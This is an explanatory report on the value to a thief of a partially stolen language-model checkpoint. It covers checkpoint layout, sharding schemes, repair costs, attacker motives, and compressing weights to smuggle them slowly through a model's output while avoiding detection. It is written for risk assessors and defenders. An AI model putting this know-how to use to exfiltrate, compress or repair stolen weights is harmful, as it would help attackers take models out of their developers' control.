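# How much a partially stolen AI model checkpoint is worth to a thief

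## What a checkpoint contains and how it is split into files

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training it on a large amount of text. The developer saves these numbers to disk, along with some other files, during training and at the end of it. Each saved set is called a checkpoint. Companies that sell access to a model often keep its checkpoints secret, because anyone with a complete copy can run the model on their own hardware, outside the company's control.

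An intruder may get away with only part of a checkpoint, because checkpoints run to hundreds or thousands of gigabytes and are spread over many files, often on many machines. The damage depends much more on which bytes are taken than on what share of them. One common way of saving a model produces a checkpoint in which the whole working model takes up just 14% of the bytes. If the model is split in one common way, a thief can hold seven eighths of the weights without having a single complete layer.

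### The parts of a model, from input to output

The tokenizer is a table and a set of rules that split input text into tokens (short words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replace each token with a number. It is stored in a small file, separate from the weights. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary.

The embedding table holds the first weights used in processing the input, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The program looks up each token's row to get a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token from then on. This table can be large. *BLOOM* (2022) describes an openly released model of the same name with 176 billion parameters. The model's card, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists 3,596,615,680 embedding parameters out of 176,247,271,424. That is 250,880 rows of 14,336 numbers, or 2% of the model.

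The vectors then pass through the layers in sequence. BLOOM has 70 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter models in Meta's Llama series have 80. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a simple activation function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. Each part adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so the vector keeps the same length from the first layer to the last.

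In some models, each layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A model without experts is called dense. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta's Llama team, is dense and has 405 billion parameters.

After the top layer, the output matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some models reuse the embedding table as the output matrix. The program chooses a token using these scores, adds it to the text and starts again.

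One layer of a Llama model of the 70-billion class takes up about 1.7 GB. The model's vectors have 8,192 numbers and its feed-forward lists have 28,672. Each layer has three feed-forward matrices, where the simpler design has two, and they contain 3 × 8,192 × 28,672, or about 705 million, weights. The four attention matrices add about 151 million. This gives the layer about 856 million weights of two bytes each, more than four fifths of them in the feed-forward part. The model's 80 layers take up 137 GB, and the embedding table and output matrix together add roughly 4 GB.

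Running the model also requires the configuration, a short text file that records how to combine the matrices. *LLaMA*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly released models, lists the settings for Meta's first Llama models, including vocabulary size, vector length, number of layers and heads, the activation function, and constants for encoding word order. In PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct Files*, the configuration takes up 813 bytes, while most of the 30 weight files are between 4.3 and 4.7 GB.

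### What training adds

In each training step, the software has the model predict tokens, measures the error, and computes a gradient for each weight, which is the direction and rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts all the weights. The most common optimizers belong to the Adam family, and Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the main part of the optimizer state. They help training resume smoothly after an interruption but aren't needed to run the finished model.

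Training also keeps two copies of the weights. The heavy computation uses 16-bit numbers because they are fast, but they are too coarse to accumulate many tiny adjustments. The optimizer therefore updates a 32-bit copy and then rounds it to 16 bits for the next step, as Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains. Software often stores this 32-bit master copy with the optimizer state. A checkpoint for resuming training contains all of this, plus a step counter that records how far the run had got. In BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states*, the public copy of BLOOM's full checkpoint, the counter appears in the folder name, "global_step95000".

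A developer ends up with many checkpoints of what outsiders think of as one model. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Llama 2-Chat, according to Hugging Face, Meta first used supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Meta published both the pretrained and post-trained versions of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A company that publishes neither version still has both, along with checkpoints from earlier in training.

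Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it copies the other's behaviour. Pruning is deliberately removing weights, heads or whole layers from a model, usually to reduce the computing resources it needs to run.

### Where the bytes are

The standard count of what training has to keep comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper from Microsoft about spreading training over many chips. For each weight, training with Adam and mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers takes 2 bytes for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy and 4 for each of the two running averages. That is 16 bytes in a chip's memory. The software recomputes gradients at every step and has no reason to save them, which leaves 14 bytes on disk. For a model with 70 billion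 weights:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB | 14.3% |
| Master copy | 4 | 280 GB | 28.6% |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 280 GB | 28.6% |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 280 GB | 28.6% |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB | 100% |

The first row is everything a person needs to run the model, apart from the tokenizer and the configuration. So a thief who takes 140 GB out of 980 GB may have the whole model in one seventh of the bytes. Someone who takes only the two running averages has 57% of the bytes but none of the weights.

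BLOOM is a good check on the arithmetic because BigScience published the sizes of both the full checkpoint, 2.3 TB, and the 16-bit weights alone, 329 GB. The weights are 14.3% of the total. BLOOM's 176.2 billion weights at two bytes each make 352 GB if a gigabyte is a billion bytes, and 328 GB if it is 2^30 bytes, so the published 329 GB must be in binary units. The public repository lists the same full checkpoint as 2.51 TB in decimal units, within 2% of what 14 bytes per weight predicts. Mixing up the two units when comparing the volume in a network log with the size of a model can cause an error of 7% for gigabytes and 10% for terabytes.

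The runnable model is one seventh of the checkpoint only under some training recipes, so an assessor has to ask which recipe was used. The size of the model hardly affects the share. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes a typical set-up in which the two running averages take 16 bits each instead of 32. This reduces the total to 10 bytes per weight, and the runnable model is then a fifth of the checkpoint. If the averages take 32 bits and the thief copied the memory of running chips instead of files on disk, the copy also includes the gradients. The total is then 16 bytes per weight, and the runnable model is an eighth of it. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that 16-byte count as its convention.

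A folder's name is also an unreliable guide to its contents. BigScience's repository has "optimizer-states" in its name, which suggests that the model itself is somewhere else. This caused confusion even among people close to the project, who had nothing to hide and no deadline. In *Update README.md*, a discussion on BLOOM's page, ybelkada proposed a new link, saying the old one led only to optimizer states. Another participant pointed out that the repository already contained the full weights, and someone confirmed this. One person in the thread admitted to not having dared to download 2.3 TB to find out.

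### Four ways of splitting a model

No single chip can hold a model of this size along with its training state, so training software divides the numbers among many chips, and each chip or group of chips tends to save its own piece, called a shard. Developers also split finished models into several files to make them easier to store and download. The data can be split in quite different ways, so two thieves missing the same fraction of it may lack different parts of the model.

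The 80-layer Llama model discussed earlier takes up 141 GB in 16-bit form. It could be split into eight equal shards of 17.6 GB, and a thief might have all but the fifth.

When a checkpoint is split **by layer**, each shard holds a run of neighbouring layers. AWS Labs' *Downloading the Llama3-70b model*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, places the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B across eight machines, with ten consecutive layers on each. A thief without the fifth group would lack all of layers 41 to 50 but have the other 70 layers intact. Losing the first group would normally also mean losing the embedding table, and losing the last would normally also mean losing the output matrix. These end pieces also make the shards uneven. BLOOM's embedding table takes 7.2 GB, compared with 4.9 GB for a layer, so its engineers balanced the shards by treating the table as a separate layer at each end of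 the model.

Most public downloads are split in a similar way. The software puts whole matrices into a file, roughly in order, until the file is full, then starts the next. It also writes an index that lists which file holds each matrix. In the example in Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the embedding table is in the first of six files and the output matrix is in the sixth. Llama 3 70B comes in 30 such files, which average 4.7 GB, or a little under three layers. A thief missing one file lacks a few neighbouring layers, and perhaps some matrices from a layer split across two files.

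**By slicing every matrix.** Here each shard has a strip of every large matrix in the model. The method works because a feed-forward part divides neatly. Write $X$ for the incoming vectors, $A$ for the matrix that lengthens them, $B$ for the matrix that shortens them again, and $f$ for the activation function. Cut $A$ into eight blocks of columns and $B$ into eight matching blocks of rows. Since $f$ treats each number separately,

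$$f(XA)\,B = f(XA_1)\,B_1 + f(XA_2)\,B_2 + \dots + f(XA_8)\,B_8$$

Eight chips can each compute one term, and the software adds up the results. Llama's third feed-forward matrix is split the same way as $A$. Attention is even easier to split because its heads are already separate, so each chip can take a few whole heads.

With this split, a thief without the fifth shard is missing one eighth of every layer, whereas the layer split left 70 layers complete and removed the other ten entirely. Each of the 80 layers lacks one of the eight terms in the sum, which accounts for 3,584 of the 28,672 numbers in the feed-forward list and 8 of the 64 attention heads. The thief also lacks a strip of the embedding table and a strip of the output matrix.

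Meta's original files follow this pattern. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA of 2023 also has 80 layers, and it came as eight files. Hugging Face's documentation says the files "each contain a part of each weight of the model", so converting them requires loading all eight into memory, 130 GB in total. A Hugging Face conversion script also lists eight shards for the 70-billion-parameter size, and in JaaackXD's *Llama-3-70B-GGUF*, a re-upload of Meta's files, the original Llama 3 shards are 17.6 GB each. Meta's download for Llama 3 70B contains the same weights twice, once as 30 files of whole matrices and once as eight files of slices. If a thief took all but one file of a set, an investigator would want to know which of the two sets it was.

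Some training software splits a model without regard to its structure. It joins the matrices end to end into one long list of numbers and cuts the list into equal ranges, one per chip. When a chip needs a layer, the other chips send it the parts of that layer it lacks. ZeRO, the method of Rajbhandari and colleagues, and Meta's Fully Sharded Data Parallel can both divide the weights, gradients and optimizer state roughly this way.

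The contents of the missing fifth range depend on how long the list was. If it ran through the entire model, a range of 17.6 GB covers about ten and a third layers at 1.7 GB each, so the loss resembles the layer split, except that the cut goes through the middle of a matrix. If the software made a separate list for each layer, the thief lacks the fifth eighth of every layer, about 107 million numbers in each. If each list starts with the attention matrices and continues with the three feed-forward matrices, the gap falls entirely inside the second feed-forward matrix. The thief then lacks a little under half of that matrix in each of the 80 layers but has all of the attention part. If the first range were missing instead, every layer would lose three of its four attention matrices and a third of the fourth, and the feed-forward part would be untouched. With matrix slicing, it matters little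 which shard is missing, because the shards are all much alike.

**Splitting by expert** is possible only in models that have experts. If an 80-layer model with 64 experts in each layer is split this way over eight shards, a thief without the fifth shard lacks 8 of the 64 experts in every layer and has the other 56 complete. If every shard also has its own copy of the attention parts, the router and the embedding table, as is common, the thief has all of those and is missing somewhat less than an eighth of the model.

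Large training runs combine these methods. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* reports using Fully Sharded Data Parallel with matrix slicing. BLOOM's engineers split the model by layer, sliced the matrices, and used ZeRO. Hugging Face notes that ZeRO typically divides only the optimizer state in such combinations. The weights and optimizer state in one checkpoint can therefore be split differently, so a thief with the files from one machine can have a different kind of gap in each.

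Training also duplicates the weights. BLOOM was trained on 384 chips and one copy of the model occupied 48, so eight copies of the weights were in memory at once, each processing different text. An intruder who could read the 48 chips holding any one copy would have had all of the weights.

The number of missing files does not determine which parts of the model a thief lacks. The Amazon guide splits Llama 3 70B into eight groups of ten layers and each group into 32 slices, making 256 files. If a thief copies all but 32 of them, an eighth of the total, the missing files could be all the slices of one group, which would leave the thief without ten whole layers, or four slices from each group, which would leave the thief without an eighth of every matrix in the model. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by the file names, which include the slice and layer-group numbers.

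## What it means for an incomplete copy to be worth something

Someone who calls a stolen part of a model "useful" may mean that it runs as it is, that a thief could repair it, or only that a thief could learn something from it. A copy that doesn't run can still be repairable, and a thief can learn something even from one that is beyond repair.

A thief who takes the 16-bit weights, the tokenizer and the configuration, but not the optimizer state, has a working model even though the checkpoint is incomplete. In a study of how AI companies can protect their weights, RAND (2024) lists only computing power and the architecture as further things such a thief needs. It put the cost of computing power to run the model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, and the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

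Suppose the thief has everything except the output matrix. The copy can't score tokens, so it can't generate text, but it looks repairable. In a Llama model with about 70 billion parameters, the missing matrix is about 1.5% of the weights, and the thief could try to train a new one while leaving the rest unchanged.

A thief who has only the output matrix cannot repair the model, because rebuilding the other 98.5% amounts to training a new one. The matrix's dimensions still give the size of the vocabulary and the length of the model's vectors. Outsiders have obtained such a matrix without a break-in. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which Carlini and colleagues recovered a model's exact final layer using only its public interface.

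The information in a fragment is probably worth little to most thieves. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's short essay on attackers' motives, says that even a complete set of weights reveals the architecture "but not much else". Banerjee makes one exception, for a model that a company trained on its own internal documents. A thief could prompt such a model to reveal trade secrets, but only with a copy that runs.

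Whether a copy is usable also depends on what the thief wants from it. A base model can already continue text, but a thief who wants an assistant would have to train it further.

### How much ability a repair brings back

To compare repairs, researchers need a measure of how much of the original ability returned. Write $s$ for the rebuilt model's score on a test, $s_0$ for the original's score, and $c$ for the score that pure guessing would get. The recovery ratio is

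$$\frac{s - c}{s_0 - c}$$

It is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing and 1 for a full recovery.

Leaving out $c$ can make a worthless copy look half repaired. Brown and colleagues tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2-1.5B, on MMLU, a four-option test covering many academic subjects. The original got 56.5% right. As a control, they replaced all its weights with random numbers and retrained it the same way as their damaged copies. It got 25.6% right. Without $c$, the recovery ratio would be 25.6 / 56.5, or 45%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives 0.6 / 31.5, or 2%.

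The control also shows how much the retraining contributes by itself. The retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what the developer had used, and it achieved almost nothing on random weights. When the same retraining restores a damaged copy, the recovery therefore depends on the weights that survived. The control matters even more when the retraining budget is much larger, since enough training will turn any set of random weights into a working model.

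The choice of test can change the ratio a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of capability. It models a score as $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$, where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the test's difficulty, $\alpha$ is a slope, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. Suppose damage lowers $\alpha C$ by 2. On an easy test where $\alpha(C - D)$ was 5 for the original model, the score drops from 99.3% to 95.3%, a recovery ratio of 96% if guessing gets nothing. On a hard test where it was 0, the same damage lowers the score from 50% to 12%, a ratio of 24%. An assessor should therefore distrust a high ratio on a test where the original scored near 100%.

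### What the copy saves the thief

A high recovery ratio doesn't make a copy valuable if the thief could have got the same ability more cheaply elsewhere. The worth of a copy therefore has to be worked out for a stated capability, such as finding software flaws at a given level. Let $A$ be the cost of the thief's cheapest other route to that capability and $R$ the cost of repairing the stolen part until it has it. Then

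$$\text{worth} = \max(0,\; A - R)$$

The three other routes are training a model from scratch, adapting an open-weight model, and distilling a model that the thief can query. If a route can't reach the capability, its cost is infinite. This is often true of distillation for the most demanding abilities because, as Brown and colleagues note, models trained to copy another model's outputs typically fall well short of that model. If no repair can reach the capability, $R$ is infinite and the worth is zero.

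The value of a partial copy depends little on the share of the weights it contains, as two invented cases show. In the first, a thief has 72 of the 80 layers of a model that cost $50 million to train, and wants to use it to write ordinary software. A free open-weight model already does that as well, so the stolen copy is worth little to the thief. In the second, a company has taken a public 80-layer model and trained only its top 16 layers to do something no public model can. A thief who steals those 16 layers can download the other 64 and have the complete model.

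| | 90% of the weights | 20% of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | $50 million | $70 million |
| Adapting an open-weight model | $0.1 million | $20 million |
| Distillation | $5 million | $8 million |
| Cheapest other route ($A$) | $0.1 million | $8 million |
| Repair ($R$) | $3 million | $0.05 million |
| Worth of the stolen part | 0 | $7.95 million |
| Worth of a complete copy | $0.1 million | $8 million |

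The thief with 90% of the weights could rebuild a $50 million model for $3 million, but would do better to use the free model. Even a complete copy would save only $100,000. Banerjee likewise argues that stolen frontier weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

The formula covers what the thief saves but leaves out the damage the thief can do with the model, which may be far greater. It can also understate what a theft changes for someone with little money. A group with $1 million could not pay for the $8 million route, but it could easily pay $50,000 for the repair, so the 16 layers would give it an ability it could not otherwise get.

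### The case for thinking a part is worth far less

Brown and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a partial theft is "far less valuable" than a full one. They model a thief who slowly smuggles weights out by hiding them in the model's ordinary output, with a fixed chance of detection each day. They count the theft as a failure if the developer notices it before all the weights are out.

The developer's risk depends heavily on how much an incomplete copy is worth. At the highest smuggling rate considered for a service that returns only text, removing an uncompressed model of 1.8 trillion weights would take 6,000 days. If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, the thief has about a 0.25% chance of removing the whole model unnoticed, but about a 30% chance of removing a fifth of it. The developer's risk is therefore about 0.25% if a fifth of the weights is worth nothing, and about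 30% if it is worth nearly as much as the whole model.

A complete copy is worth $A$, the cost of the cheapest other route, and a partial copy is worth $A - R$, where $R$ is the cost of repair. The partial copy is worth far less only if $R$ is nearly as large as $A$. For a model with no cheap substitute, that assumption holds only if three premises are all true of the theft.

**The thief can't simply skip the missing parts.** The reason to believe this is that training adjusts all the layers together, so each one depends on the output of the layers below it. But each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so a program can leave one out and still pass on a vector of the right length. Researchers could check the premise for a particular gap by removing the same parts from a similar open-weight model and running the rest without retraining. A high recovery ratio on a test of the capability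 in question would refute the premise for that gap.

**Replacing the missing parts costs nearly as much as making the whole model.** This claim would be false if a repair brought the recovery ratio close to 1 for a small fraction of the original training cost, while random weights given the same training stayed near chance. In Brown and colleagues' own experiments, a billion tokens of retraining restored most of the ability of heavily compressed models, which is some evidence against the claim. But compression makes every weight less precise without removing any, so the result doesn't settle what happens when whole pieces are missing.

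Evidence about whether the thief can get the missing parts elsewhere has to come more from the incident and the model's history than from laboratory work. The developer may have started from a public model, the intruder may have reached a second machine that held the other shards, or an earlier leak may have included the missing layers. The live model is another possible source, since a model's final layer has been recovered through a public interface.

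A refutation applies only to the kind of gap and the capability the researchers tested. For example, a model that still answers factual questions without its 40th layer may no longer be able to carry out a long programming task.

### How worth depends on the thief

The costs in the formula differ from one thief to another, and some thieves don't want the capability at all. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, which helps predict who could carry out a theft, but the worth of an incomplete copy depends just as much on the thief's motive.

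A state can usually afford the chips and engineers for a repair, and it may have no lawful way to get an equivalent model. Banerjee sees the most value in a model that its developer uses internally but hasn't released, if that model speeds up AI research. A country that is behind could use it to catch up. No public model can substitute for it, so $A$ is high, and a state might think a long and uncertain repair is worthwhile.

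A rival AI company could repair an incomplete copy more cheaply than almost anyone. But it is also good at training models, so its other ways of getting one are cheap too, and it would run a large legal risk by selling anything built on stolen weights. A fragment that is useful only for what it reveals about the design is worth more to a rival than to other thieves, because the rival can apply what it learns to its own models. Banerjee doubts that anyone would profit by offering a stolen model to the public, since the original developer has more hardware and lower costs and could respond by releasing its best model.

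The cost of repairing the checkpoint hardly matters to an extortionist, whose price depends on what the developer would pay to keep the files private. One genuine shard may be enough to prove possession. The amount the developer would pay depends on what it thinks others could do with the files. It can refuse to pay with more confidence if it knows that the layers missing from the stolen copy are expensive to replace.

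A vandal, or an activist who believes that all models should be public, may publish whatever part they have. Anyone can then try to repair it, including people with far better equipment than the thief, and someone else may hold the missing piece. An assessor should therefore value a published part by its worth to the most capable person likely to download it. If the thief can sell the part, the same applies to the most capable likely buyer. Banerjee suggests that other states might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but doubts that they are worth that much. Publication also can't be undone. RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked irretrievably by 2024.

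### How quickly worth falls

The cost of the other routes drops as AI methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate how fast by asking how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of capability. They first compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, where the training method is the same, to see how much capability extra computation buys. They then attributed the remaining improvement in the best models over time to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate it halves in

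$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 6} \approx 4.6 \text{ months}$$

An incomplete copy can lose its worth sooner than a complete one. Suppose the thief's only alternative is to train from scratch, which costs $50 million on the day of the theft and, because methods improve, $25 million 4.6 months later. The worth of a complete copy falls from $50 million to $25 million in that time. The worth of an incomplete copy that needs $25 million of repair falls from $25 million to nothing, assuming the cost of repair stays the same. If better methods made repair cheaper at the same rate as training, both copies would lose half their worth.

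The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave rates from 4 to 20 times a year, and the full range was 1 to 50. At a rate of 1 the cost would not fall, and at 50 it would halve in about two months. A second method, which followed the most efficiently trained models instead of the most capable ones, gave about ninefold. Both methods assume that progress is equally fast for small and large training runs. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones, so a single yearly rate may be wrong for a particular model.

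Anthropic's recent account of its own models fits a rapid fall. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training curves on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capability over the past few years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. The largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

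A thief who trained a model from scratch without Anthropic's methods would have to pay for much more than one successful run. If a chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $140 million. But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes serving customers, so it isn't the price of a model.

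For most capabilities, an open-weight model will arrive before the cost of training has fallen very far. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a publicly available closed model had first reached the general index score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, 93 days earlier. If the cost of training from scratch falls sixfold a year, it falls by only 37% in that time. The worth of a stolen copy of a released model would thus decline gradually for about three months, then drop almost to zero once anyone could download an equivalent.

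The delay is longer for some capabilities. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months in general ability since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar 4.4 months for the length of task a model can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cybersecurity, which the UK's AI Security Institute put at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A thief who wants a model for hacking may therefore have two or three months longer to finish a repair than one who wants a general assistant.

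These lags start from a closed model's release, but companies have stronger models internally before then. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 and came out 84 days later. At that pace, the 6.9-point gap is about four months of progress. Including the lag after release, someone who stole part of the internal model would have roughly seven months to repair it before open-weight models caught up.

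## When fewer bytes still hold the whole model

A thief who has copied 17.6 GB from the 80-layer Llama model may have one of its eight shards, which holds an eighth of the weights, or may have all of the weights, stored at two bits each instead of sixteen. The two-bit copy is less precise, but it may run immediately or after some further training. A log of network traffic would look the same in both cases.

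Engineers routinely store weights in fewer bits to save memory, a technique called quantization. At a given file size, a less precise copy of the whole model usually works better than a precise copy with parts missing. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) compared ways of halving the size of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Quantization preserved its text prediction better than every kind of pruning, which removes weights, and pruning in regular blocks did worst.

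When the file is very small, a partial copy of the model can match or beat a complete one of the same size. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) tested a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on programming problems. Cutting the weights to three bits barely hurt its performance. At two bits, the complete model did worse on one test than an equally large copy with fewer experts but four or five bits per weight, and the two tied on another test. *REAP the Experts* (2025) puts the crossover at about four bits. In both studies, though, the researchers kept the most useful experts. A thief whose download stops halfway can't choose which parts are missing, so their loss would probably do more harm.

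### How a short list can replace the weights

The simplest kind of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values. Two bits per weight allow four values, and one bit allows two. To use less than one bit per weight, the software has to compress several weights together.

Suppose it cuts a matrix into groups of eight neighbouring weights, each group taking up 128 bits. It makes a list of 256 typical groups, then replaces each real group with the position of the closest entry in the list. That position takes eight bits, or one bit per weight. The list takes up only 4 KB, compared with 470 MB for one feed-forward matrix of the 80-layer Llama model.

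K-means clustering is a common way to choose the entries. The software starts with a rough list, matches every group to its closest entry, replaces each entry with the average of the groups matched to it, and repeats. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that values chosen by k-means work better at low bit-widths than the usual evenly spaced ones.

Brown and colleagues use a layered version of this method. After the first pass they subtract the compressed matrix from the original and compress the difference with another list, for up to four rounds. With $m$ lists of $K$ entries each and groups of $g$ weights, the cost is

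$$\frac{m \log_2 K}{g} \text{ bits per weight}$$

plus a little for the lists and some scaling factors. Two lists of 256 entries and groups of eight give two bits per weight.

A company serving users needs a compressed format that its chips can unpack at full speed for every token, and the model has to work well in that format. A thief needs the small file only for the transfer, and can then expand it to 16 bits and spend days training the weights, with no need to compress them again.

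### What Brown and colleagues found

Brown and colleagues compressed two open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, to three sizes each. They then expanded the copies and repaired them by training on general text and example conversations, using 1 billion tokens for the smaller model and only 50 million for the larger one. The recovery ratios below count an MMLU score of 25%, which is what guessing would get, as zero. The last column shows the error in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

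| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Recovery ratio | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5% | 100% | 3.28 |
| Compressed and repaired | 2.03 | 55.5% | 97% | 3.33 |
| Compressed and repaired | 1.15 | 54.9% | 95% | 3.69 |
| Compressed and repaired | 0.58 | 48.4% | 74% | 4.27 |
| Random weights, same training | – | 25.6% | 2% | 6.07 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5% | 100% | 2.55 |
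| Compressed and repaired | 3.01 | 65.5% | 89% | 2.81 |
| Compressed and repaired | 2.26 | 61.2% | 80% | 3.16 |
| Compressed and repaired | 1.5 | 48.5% | 52% | 3.22 |
| Random weights, same training | – | 27.4% | 5% | 6.0 |

The row labels in the paper's table are reversed, with the 0.58-bit copy labeled "low compression" and the 2.03-bit copy "high compression". This report follows the paper's text in pairing scores with bit levels.

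Repairing the small model would cost less than $15 at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for a full training run. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a billion tokens required about $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about six hours' work at that speed. If a model that cost $50 million to train also needed only 1/7,000 of its original training, the repair would cost about $7,000, but Brown and colleagues did not repair any models of that size.

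The MMLU scores understate the damage. At 1.15 bits the small model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but its prediction loss rose by 0.41. On geometric average, it gave the correct next token about two thirds of the probability that the original did. At 0.58 bits it gave a little over a third.

The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse at similar bit levels. At 1.5 bits it recovered 52% of its MMLU score above guessing, or 49% if the baseline is the random-weight control's score of 27.4%. It also scored lower than the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download, so the stolen copy would have been worth nothing to a thief for answering questions like these.

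That doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress, because the larger model got a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller one. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They compressed models of several sizes, and the compressed weights tended to be closer to the originals in the larger ones.

### The claim of 16 to 100 times

Brown and colleagues say that a thief could compress a model 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". In an earlier workshop version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika claimed compression of only up to 16 times.

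The test scores support a figure slightly below the bottom of that range. The strongest evidence for 16 times is the small model at 1.15 bits, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 makes a model only about 14 times smaller. The smallest copy with an MMLU score, at 0.58 bits, was 28 times smaller than the original and had lost a quarter of its score above guessing.

The case for 100-fold compression rests on Llama 3 70B, whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. Brown and colleagues lacked the computing resources to fully test what that copy could do, and the closeness of its weights is a poor guide to its performance. In *ThinkBit*, a Microsoft paper on two-bit models, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) raised a compressed model's score on a mathematics test from 14.8% to 47.5% by adjusting its scaling factors, though the average error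 in its weights hardly changed.

In Brown and colleagues' smuggling scenario, even 14-fold compression shortens the transfer from 6,000 days to about 430 and raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from 0.25% to 65%. With the 32-fold compression they assume, the transfer takes 188 days and the chance is 83%. Both chances are well above the 30% for an uncompressed fifth of the weights, so an assessor should seriously consider that a slow leak may have been a compressed copy of the whole model.

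These figures don't include the computing needed to compress the weights, which the thief would have to do on the developer's machines, where the developer might notice it. Making the weights harder to compress helps much less. Brown and colleagues trained a model for 100 million tokens to do this, and it became only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

### Evidence from other low-bit models

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The entry *Aggressive Compression Model Theft*, in the security company Promptfoo's catalogue of AI attacks, lists no reproduction. Research on models compressed to run on small devices offers a partial check.

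Sukthanker and Cameron tested several compressed versions of the Qwen3 models, including their own and a family called Bonsai. The recovery ratios calculated from their scores depend heavily on the test. MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics problems, and AIME consists of problems from a harder competition.

| Compressed model | Bits per parameter | MMLU | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
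| 1-bit Bonsai, 1.7B | 1.15 | 55% | 31% | 2% |
| 1-bit Bonsai, 8B | 1.13 | 68% | 74% | 18% |
| ThinkBit, 1.7B | 2.42 | 72% | 80% | 30% |
| ThinkBit, 8B | 2.03 | 83% | 95% | 66% |

The smallest Bonsai model had the same number of bits per parameter as Brown and colleagues' best case, but it recovered 55% on MMLU where theirs recovered 95%. Part of the gap may come from the format, since Bonsai has to run in compressed form and a thief's copy doesn't. The AIME column suggests that relying on MMLU is risky, because a copy that still answers most multiple-choice questions may have lost nearly all of its ability to solve long problems.

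Badly compressed models often fail to finish their reasoning. Before compression, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 99% of its attempts at the MATH-500 problems, while several two-bit versions completed between 55% and 88%. Sukthanker and Cameron also found that leaving out steps of their method barely affected the average score on seven standard tests but cut the MATH-500 score from 43% to between 28% and 37%.

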